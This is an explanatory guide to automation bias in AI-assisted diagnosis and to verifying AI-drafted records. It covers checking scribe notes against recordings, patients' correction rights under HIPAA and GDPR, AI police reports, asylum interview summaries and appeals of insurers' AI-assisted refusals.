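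*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an output because a machine gave it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

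Doctors may not expect to rely too much on AI themselves. Most of the 10 physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would disregard an AI system that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to liability. Yet all 10 worried about physicians relying on it too much, and one admitted that on a busy day it would be tempting not to think.

### Trials with language models

Language models can give reasons in prose instead of coloured patches on an image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases.

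The radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning steps helped the radiologists recognise errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses give this conclusion little support. Radiologists adopted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of those that came without it. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests that few checked the steps closely.

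Some of the gain may reflect better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded many of the cases where AI support mattered most. Radiologists were most likely to follow wrong advice when given the list of five, adopting its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong.

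Other experiments also give little sign that explanations help people reject errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues. Explanations, including some from language models, made lay people in those experiments more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

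Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, and those who received answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

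A doctor's agreement with a wrong AI output does not by itself show that the doctor deferred to it, because the doctor may have made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. AI support raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the system was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

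All these experiments used written cases or simulated patients, so mistakes harmed nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot beforehand. This is some evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong diagnosis.

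### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations so often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. A faithful account of how the model reached the answer may help a developer fix the model, but it usually does not show a doctor whether the answer is right.

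The paper's main example is a maze. Someone asked whether it has a way out would normally have to search for one. If an AI system draws a route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way out, but it can't show that there is none, because another route might work even if the drawn one fails.

The time needed to check an output matters because a busy clinician cannot check everything. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong and a check always reveals the error. If each check takes 20 minutes, a doctor spends an average of 400 minutes for every error she finds. If a link to the deciding test result cuts each check to 20 seconds, she spends less than seven minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify.

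Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a gain from explanations. But Fok and Weld were classifying existing results, and the five successes came from maze and question-answering tasks. Only one of the 29 results, on treating sepsis, was medical.

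The theory fits Jabbour's experiment fairly well. A doctor cannot tell from a highlighted patch of lung whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong", since a model can make a bad decision for a credible reason. They also expect explanations to help sometimes by exposing an obvious flaw, but the highlighted bones apparently did not help.

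Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some studies. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI output came with heat maps than when it did not. The heat maps made them more likely to follow correct outputs and to overrule wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes another experiment in which explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

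Senoner's and Jabbour's results could differ because the AI's explanations were easier to check in Senoner's study. A radiologist can look at the spot a heat map marks as a lesion and judge whether one is there, but no single spot can show why a patient is short of breath. The studies also had different participants, with hospital generalists in Jabbour's and specialists in reading images in Senoner's.

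Citations are a harder test for the theory, because a linked source should be one of the easiest things to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical texts. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

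Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The results look different when CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physicians who switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong: physicians who kept their own correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

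The numbers for wrong answers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers had good citations. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to find a citation convincing and to change her mind. Even so, a fall from 92% to 35% is large enough to worry about.

The citations helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but not reliably. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and the published percentages imply that a majority found support for 143 of CORA's 168 correct answers, but also for 11 of its 24 wrong ones, nearly half. A textbook passage can be accurate, easy to find and about the right drug without showing that the patient has the disease the drug treats.

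Fok and Weld's claim should therefore be read as requiring a check that gives a different result when the AI's answer is wrong, not just one that is easy to do. Clinicians can test any explanation by asking how it would look if the output were wrong. Blake's old scan passes this test because a new cancer would not have been there at the same size ten years ago. A heat map over the nodule would probably highlight the same place whether the nodule was a tumour or a scar, so it fails.

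Information that doesn't explain an AI output can also help clinicians decide where to focus their effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

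The physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show how much the traffic light contributed on its own. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because several models may make the same natural errors. A hospital that wants to use such a light should first test it on errors its own system has made.

### Whether good performance is enough

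Doctors have long prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works, because trials show it is effective. Some researchers take a similar view of AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that common explanation methods may not achieve their aims for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation.

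The accuracy results give this view some support. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. In Chanda's, CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements where exactly one side was right. Fok and Weld say that deferring to a system far more reliable than its user is the right strategy, even on the rare occasion when it turns out badly.

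The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because an AI output often reaches the clinician without the equivalent of a drug label. The label states what the drug treats, who should not take it and what it interacts with, so a doctor can tell when the trial results do not apply. The comparison is a good argument against demanding a full account of how the AI works, but it also supports asking for the AI's intended use, which patients it was tested on and the data behind the output.

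Suppose an AI system is correct for 90% of patients on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is correct for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the system will be correct for 18 of those and the doctor for 8. A doctor who always defers to the system will be correct for 90 patients, while one who could tell who was right in each disagreement would be correct for 98.

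Given the accuracy figures, the doctor is more likely to be right if she follows the system, but she can't use them to identify the 8 patients. She needs information specific to the case to do that. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a clinician who does not know the system's reasons may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it, which they call the "reconciliation problem." They add that information about reliability can sometimes justify accepting or overriding an output without any explanation of the model.

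The most useful case-specific information is often a fact that the system lacked and that justifies overruling it. Experiments with written cases give doctors little chance to use such facts, since the doctor and the model see the same text and images. A system that outperforms doctors on written cases may still be wrong about the patients for whom such facts matter.

How much explanation a clinician needs also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management*, citing a systematic review, says that accurate but opaque systems can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions require detailed justification. This seems right, but the justification for surgery should come from evidence a clinician can check, such as a biopsy, rather than from a persuasive paragraph written by the model.

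### Recording an override

Physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study were unsure how to document their response to an AI recommendation. One imagined a lawyer asking which guidelines had led to a rejection and how well the doctor knew them, and said, "I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used." Another felt safer prescribing after talking to a specialist or noting that they had read the specialist's records.

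A specific reason is easier to defend than a general one. "Does not match guidelines" invites exactly the question this physician feared. Blake's radiologist might write:

> The AI nodule score was 87% on 12 May at 10:40. Before I saw the score, I thought the nodule was probably an old scar. The system did not have the 2016 scan, which shows the same nodule at the same size. I have not followed the score. I plan to repeat the scan in six months and biopsy the nodule if it has grown.

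Another doctor can check this note against the two scans without access to the model. Blake can also see from it what evidence would change the plan. If the radiologist had accepted the score, she should have recorded that too, with the finding that persuaded her, because a tired clinician has a motive to accept the score when only overrides need a written reason.

Hospitals should tell clinicians who will see these records and whether a court could obtain them. Mansi and Riedl recommend giving clinicians the relevant legal information, even if that means saying nobody yet knows the risk.

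Doctors interviewed by Mansi and colleagues wanted to see whether other clinicians had accepted or rejected a recommendation, and why. One said a rejection by a pain specialist would carry more weight than one by a third-year trainee, so the record should show who made the decision. Participants also wanted a way to report errors and to know how soon someone would answer. One doctor said an answer to a medical question should take no more than 20 minutes.

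## How to check an AI-written record against its source

Anyone who has Blake's two scans can check what her radiologist wrote about them. Lund's note is harder to check because its source is a conversation, which may survive only as a recording that the clinic plans to delete. Somebody has to compare each statement in the note with what people said in the consulting room, but they don't need access to the scribe's model to do it.

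### The procedure

1. Preserve the source material and the first draft. For Lund, the source material is the audio, the transcript the scribe made from it, and anything else the scribe used, such as an old medication list. The first draft is the text as the AI wrote it, before the doctor changed anything.
2. Split the record into single statements. "He stopped his blood thinner last month and has had no bruising" makes three claims, and one can be wrong while the others are right.
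3. Find the passage in the source that supports each statement. Use the audio if it exists, because the transcript may contain the scribe's mistakes.
4. Mark each statement as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It is unsupported if the source neither confirms it nor conflicts with it.
5. Read or listen to the whole source for omissions. List the facts that matter, then look for each of them in the record.

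Suppose Lund's recording still exists. He says that he takes his blood thinner every morning. He then talks about the ibuprofen he used for a sore knee and adds, "I stopped it last month." Later he mentions two nosebleeds. Part of the check would look like this:

| Statement in the note | What the recording contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| He has stopped his blood thinner | He takes it every morning, and the drug he stopped was ibuprofen | Contradicted |
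| He has had no bruising | The doctor asks about bruising and he says he has had none | Supported |
| His blood pressure was 132/80 | Nobody mentions a reading | Unsupported |
| He had a kidney test today | The doctor asks him to book one for next week | Contradicted |

The blood pressure may well be right, because the doctor could have read it off the monitor without saying it aloud. Anyone checking the record needs to compare an unsupported statement with a second source, here the monitor's log, before calling it made up.

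The nosebleeds aren't in the note, so they can't appear in the table, and a checker would find them only at the fifth step. They may be the most important thing Lund said, since a blood thinner makes bleeding more likely.

Some errors are obvious without checking the source. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", which any reader would notice. The error in Lund's note is harder to spot because the note names a real drug from his own medication list.

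### What source links can and cannot show

Finding the supporting passages takes most of the time. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 13,290 statements about hospital patients with the patients' charts. Three clinicians marked each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need more than an hour and a half to check a note with 40 statements.

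A *source link* points from a statement in a record to the source passage that supports it. If links cut each check to 15 seconds, a note that needs 40 checks would take 10 minutes.

A link can also point to a passage that doesn't support the statement. In Lund's note, the link from "stopped his blood thinner" might lead to "I stopped it last month". The passage is real and seems to fit, but a reader has to check the previous sentence to learn that "it" was the ibuprofen.

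A passage in the source can be misleading without the words that follow it. In one consultation examined in *One note in three*, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the idea in favour of an arm brace. Two of the three scribes recorded the splint as care the patient had received. A link to the suggestion alone would appear to confirm this, so anyone who follows a link should also read a few sentences on either side of the passage.

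Links cannot reveal omissions, because a fact missing from the note has no statement to link from. A note could have 40 correct links and still leave out the nosebleeds. Software could help by highlighting the parts of the transcript that no statement cites, but these would include greetings, small talk and much else that doesn't belong in a note, so a person would still have to pick out what matters.

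### Measured error rates

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations. They called a sentence a *hallucination* if the transcript contained no evidence for it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI-drafted notes from their own appointments with real patients. *One note in three* ran the same 142 mock consultations through each of its three scribes.

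| Source | Notes checked | Errors found | How serious they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes, from 25 consultations and 18 experimental set-ups | 1.47% of note sentences were hallucinations, and the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences | 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed diagnosis or treatment |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from 2024 | 18% of notes had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination and 9.3% a real detail wrongly included or attributed | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it |
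| *One note in three* | 565 notes from 2026 | 31.3% of notes had at least one error that a panel of AI reviewers upheld | 476 of 617 graded findings could plausibly have affected care or safety |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious. But omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations by 286 to 84. A doctor who checks only the sentences in the record would miss the omissions.

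Their rates also varied with the instructions they gave GPT-4. They tested their two best set-ups on 25 notes each. One produced one serious hallucination and ten serious omissions, and the other produced two serious hallucinations and no serious omissions. The researchers were improving their own product with a model that is now old, so the averages are weak evidence of how the scribe in a particular clinic performs today. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

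Taylor's physicians usually rated a draft within hours of the appointment, but they relied on memory rather than a recording, so they may have missed errors. They reported one error similar to Lund's, in which the draft confused a medicine the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before. The physician rated the risk of harm at 3 out of 5.

The share of notes with errors reported in *One note in three* depends heavily on the AI reviewers' instructions. The panel of reviewers was told to reject any alleged error it could defensibly reject, and it found errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When one of the same models reviewed the sample again, with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5%. Two clinicians also looked at 13 alleged errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real.

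The strict count therefore probably misses real errors. But it may also be too high for ordinary clinics, because the scribes had no patient records and sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. Without those errors, the rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A hospital that asks a vendor for its error rate should also ask what the vendor counted as an error.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. *One note in three* cites a vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same appointments. The comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe, but Lund's note needs correcting whichever kind is better on average.

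### Choosing which statements to check

An error rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a note contains many statements. If it has 40 and each has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same notes, which lowers the share of notes that contain one. But even a good scribe will produce many notes with errors.

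A doctor with little time might check only a sample. If 2 of the 40 statements are wrong and she checks 10 at random, she has a 44% chance of finding at least one error and a 6% chance of finding both. She would have to check 27 statements to have a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

She would do better to start with the statements most likely to be wrong and to cause harm. In *One note in three*, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note halved a prescribed dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might have withheld aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

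Scribes also reported physical examinations in notes of telephone calls and recorded planned tests as completed. One scribe often left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. A short check should therefore cover allergies, every medicine and dose, the examination, the diagnosis, and anything the note describes as already done.

Lund could use the same list when he reads his note at home. He doesn't need medical training to notice that the note names the wrong drug.

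### Automated checkers

Chung and colleagues' VeriFact system automates the second, third and fourth steps, using the patient's chart as the source. It splits a text into statements and retrieves up to 50 facts from the chart for each one. A language model then marks each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

VeriFact's best version agreed with the clinicians' settled verdicts on 92.7% of sentences in AI-written hospital summaries. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the same sentences. When the researchers split the text into shorter claims, agreement was 88.8% for VeriFact and 88.5% among clinicians. The comparison somewhat favors VeriFact, since a settled verdict is less erratic than one clinician's opinion. *One note in three* cites a 2026 version of the work with 93.2% agreement.

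A checker can agree with clinicians often and still be poor at catching errors, because one that approved everything would agree with them on every sound statement. Clinicians themselves found the doubtful statements hardest. Agreement among them was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one of them had marked as not supported. A hospital should ask how many of the wrong statements a checker catches, as well as how often it agrees with clinicians.

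VeriFact also treats the chart as true. Lund's chart would list the blood thinner as a current medicine, so the system might flag the new note. But it might equally flag a correct note about a patient who really had stopped the drug that week, because the chart would not yet show the change. Once somebody files the faulty note, it becomes part of the chart used to check later notes.

VeriFact also cannot detect omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether other AI checkers could. They made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact, gave the checkers the transcript, and counted how often each checker rated the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note had an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was missing a fact.

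Rewording the question, taking repeated votes and automatically tuning the instructions did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues had more success when they told the checker to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, as in the fifth step above. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both tended to fail when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example under the wrong heading.

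A clean result from such a checker is weak reassurance. If 18% of notes have an omission, as in Taylor's study, a clean result from the second version would lower a note's chance of having one only to about 13%. The benefit could be even smaller in practice, because the settings that worked on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

### What doctors miss when they sign

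Clinics rely on the doctor who signs the note to catch the software's errors. Few studies have measured how well this works. *One note in three* counted errors in the drafts but did not test how many a signing doctor would have noticed.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small test in which six physicians finished notes from AI drafts. One draft included a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the false treatments, but the least experienced left them in. An audit of 50 drafts also found six omissions. When the same six physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so doctors probably don't consider these items vital.

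A larger comparison is available for older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which still left about one note in 13 with such an error. Fluent errors like Lund's may be harder to catch than the garbled words that dictation software tends to produce.

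Doctors vary greatly in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In Taylor's study, the average share of words that a physician edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 14.9% of notes went into the record without any edits. A doctor who leaves a note unedited may not be careless, because the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. They could not report errors they had overlooked, and automation bias makes some oversights likely.

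It is unclear whether doctors find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *For the record* points out that nothing on the page looks wrong when a fact is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. A doctor who remembers the appointment also has an advantage over later readers. A hospital could measure how well its own doctors catch errors by keeping a sample of recordings and first drafts, then counting how many errors remain in the signed notes.

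### The right to see and correct a record

Lund can ask for his note and have it corrected without proving that an AI wrote it. In the United States, his rights come from the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which applies to most health care providers and insurers. In the EU, they come from the GDPR.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the record | The provider has 30 days, and can take 30 more if it explains the delay | The organisation has one month, and can take two more if the request is complex |
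| Correcting it | The patient can ask for an amendment. The provider has 60 days, and can take 30 more | The person can have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed |
| Main grounds for refusal | The record is accurate and complete; somebody else created it and is still available to amend it; or it is outside the records the patient has a right to see | The data are accurate and complete for their purpose, or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive |
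| After a refusal | The patient can file a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach to the record, and can complain to the health department | The person can complain to the data protection authority or go to court |
| Telling others | The provider must inform people the patient names, and others who may rely on the error to the patient's harm | The organisation must tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

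The most likely dispute is over whether the note is accurate. A clinic may defend a diagnosis that later proved wrong as a correct record of what the doctor believed at the time. It can't defend "he has stopped his blood thinner" that way, because that is a statement of fact about Lund. He should still send evidence, such as the relevant minute of the recording or his pharmacy record.

If the clinic forwarded Lund's note to a hospital, the hospital may refuse to amend it and refer him to the clinic because the clinic created the record. He should therefore start with the clinic and ask it to pass on the correction.

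An amendment usually adds to a medical record rather than erasing the original. Under HIPAA, the provider can attach the correction or link to it. Lund should check that the clinic has also changed his medication list, because the next doctor may look at the list without opening the note. His request could be short:

> Your note of 6 May says that I have stopped my blood thinner. I stopped ibuprofen, not the blood thinner. Please compare the note with the recording, correct the note and my medication list, and tell everyone who received them. Please also add the two nosebleeds I mentioned. Keep the recording, the transcript and the first AI draft until this is settled.

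He should telephone the clinic as well, because the legal deadlines are far too long for an error this dangerous.

### What happens if the clinic deletes the audio

Lund's right to the recording is less certain than his right to the note. HIPAA's right of access covers medical and billing records and other records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients. A clinic could argue that this excludes the audio because it used the audio only to draft the note. Under the GDPR, a recording of his voice is personal data, so he can ask for a copy while the clinic or its vendor holds it, subject to the rights of other people on the recording.

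Neither law gives the clinic a fixed period for keeping the audio. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but Article 18 lets a person ask an organisation to keep such data if the person needs them for a legal claim. It also lets the person restrict the use of disputed data while the organisation checks their accuracy. Lund has to make such a request before the recording is deleted.

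The effect of deleting the recording depends on what the disputed statement is about. Lund can still show that he takes a blood thinner, for example with a blood test. But the recording may be the only good evidence of what he and the doctor said.

*One note in three* gives an example of a note that misreported the conversation itself. A clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had explained them during the consultation. If the patient later had a serious bleed and said nobody had warned her, the note would support the clinician. Without the audio, she would have only her memory to challenge it. The transcript would help if it survived, but the note's error could have come from a mistake in the transcript.

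Deleting the recording also weakens the clinic's position. The GDPR makes the clinic responsible for demonstrating that its note is accurate, and it can no longer use the recording to do so. But in practice the note stands unless someone successfully challenges it, so the patient usually loses more.

Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings, which may capture family members, other patients in the corridor, or private remarks that don't belong in a medical file. Leaked audio would also be worse than leaked notes. A reasonable policy would keep the audio until the patient has had time to read the note, and would suspend deletion if somebody disputes the note. If a clinic deletes audio after 14 days but takes 30 to supply the note, the patient can't check one against the other. If it supplied notes within a week and kept the audio for 90 days, patients would have nearly three months to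 find a mistake.

Keeping the scribe's first draft is much less intrusive than keeping the audio, and the draft can show who introduced an error, which the audio can't. If the error "stopped his blood thinner" appears in the draft, the scribe introduced it, and if it appears only in the signed note, the doctor did.

### AI-drafted police reports

Police officers in the United States also use AI to draft records from recordings. Axon's Draft One writes a report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then edits and signs it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the product hides which parts the AI wrote. If a report proves false, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the AI wrote the false part.

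California regulates police reports written with AI under SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the law's main requirements: each page must disclose that the department used AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

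The department must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, according to the bill's author in a California Senate press release. A bill analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI". *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, describes a wider duty to keep all drafts. It adds that the software must log who used the AI, who edited the report and which video footage the AI used.

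These rules would help a defence lawyer trace an error. Suppose the report says that a suspect reached for his waistband, but the footage doesn't show it. The officer may have seen something the camera missed. But if the sentence was already in the first draft, it probably didn't come from the officer's memory. The lawyer can then ask why the officer signed it.

The lawyer can't present the draft as the officer's own earlier account. According to a later California Legislature analysis, AI drafts do not count as an officer's official statement. This is fair to officers, who shouldn't have to answer for words they deleted, and it doesn't stop the lawyer from comparing the two versions.

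SB 524 secures the first step of the procedure better than HIPAA or the GDPR does for a clinic note. But naming the footage doesn't link each sentence to a moment in it, and the lawyer may have to watch hours of video to find what the report left out. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, warns that "police narratives become the default truth" even when they contain errors. The new records will make little difference when nobody has time to compare them. EFF calls the law a good first step and says stronger rules, or even a ban, may be necessary.

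### Summaries of asylum interviews

In Britain, the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises transcripts of interviews with people seeking asylum, which can exceed 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot, officials who had the summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average.

The summaries contained no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said this reduced the time they saved. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source, which could easily use up the 23 minutes.

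Specialists read every summary before officials used it in the pilot, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse, but the officials had seen only the summaries that passed this inspection. The pilot therefore couldn't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches the person deciding a claim. Even after the inspection, 23% of the 26 users who answered the survey, probably six officials, were not fully confident in the summaries.

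Omissions can be especially damaging. If the summary mentions only one of two arrests an applicant described, an official may think the applicant is inventing the other when they bring it up again. The Home Office says that the tool is an aid and doesn't replace any part of the decision. A legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN argues that the tool creates new text for the official to consider, rather than just organising the existing evidence. The opinion is more convincing, because an official who has read the summary may look in the transcript mainly for what the summary mentions.

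Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also raises the added risk of error when AI summarises interviews with people whose first language isn't English. If an interpreter mistranslated an answer, the summary could match the transcript and still be wrong. To find the error, the applicant would need an audio recording and someone who speaks the language.

In a 2026 answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister said the Home Office was not yet using the summary tool operationally. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* says that applicants are not told when officials use AI tools in their cases. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for full transparency, an independent investigation and remedies for affected applicants.

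Asylum applicants would have one advantage over Lund, because the interview transcript is a formal part of the case and should still exist when they appeal. Their lawyers could compare it with the summary line by line, but only if they knew there was a summary to ask for.

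## How to appeal an insurer's AI-assisted refusal

An insurance appeal, like a correction to a medical note, relies on someone comparing a statement, such as "she no longer needs daily skilled care", with the patient's chart. But Holt has less time than Lund, because her nursing home may bill her for every day after her insurer stops paying.

Suppose she has a Medicare Advantage plan, which provides Medicare benefits through a private insurer. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

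### Read the notice and find the coverage rule

Before a plan stops paying for nursing-home care, it sends a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Members who think their care should continue have the right to a fast appeal, according to Medicare Interactive. Holt should appeal by the deadline printed on the notice, which may be only a day or two away. She should also give the nursing home a copy of the notice at once, because its staff hold most of her evidence.

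CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the federal agency that runs Medicare, says the plan must prove that ending coverage is correct and give a specific and detailed explanation, including the coverage rules it applied. Holt's letter gives only a conclusion, so she should ask for the facts behind it.

She then needs the coverage rule. Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. She needs different evidence for each part of the rule.

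| Part of the rule | What the insurer might say | What Holt needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| The care is skilled | She only needs help getting to the toilet | Why a physiotherapist has to treat her or supervise the exercises |
| She needs it daily | Two or three sessions a week would be enough | The treatment plan and the record of sessions |
| She can get it only in the facility | She could have therapy at home | She lives alone, cannot get out of bed safely, and has no local service that could provide daily therapy |

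Medicare doesn't cover a nursing-home stay for someone who only needs help with everyday tasks, so Holt's evidence should show that she is receiving skilled treatment for the difficulty described in the physiotherapist's note.

The table also shows when a mistake in the model's input data would matter. If the insurer's file wrongly says Holt lives with a daughter, the error affects the third part of the rule. She can correct it with proof that she lives alone, whether or not the mistake changed the model's prediction.

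CMS requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules and allows internal criteria only where those rules are not fully established. A plan must publish any such criteria on a free public website and support them with widely used treatment guidelines or good clinical research. A rule that hip patients must go home after 14 days would be hard to defend under either requirement.

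### Ask for the file and the reviewer

The most useful point for Holt in the CMS memo is that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care on that prediction alone. Before it issues the notice, the plan must reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care.

Holt's lawyer can check this from the dates in the file. If the last assessment is from day 6 and the notice is from day 12, the lawyer should ask what information the plan had about her condition on day 12. The lawyer can ask that without the model's formula, or even proof that the insurer used a model.

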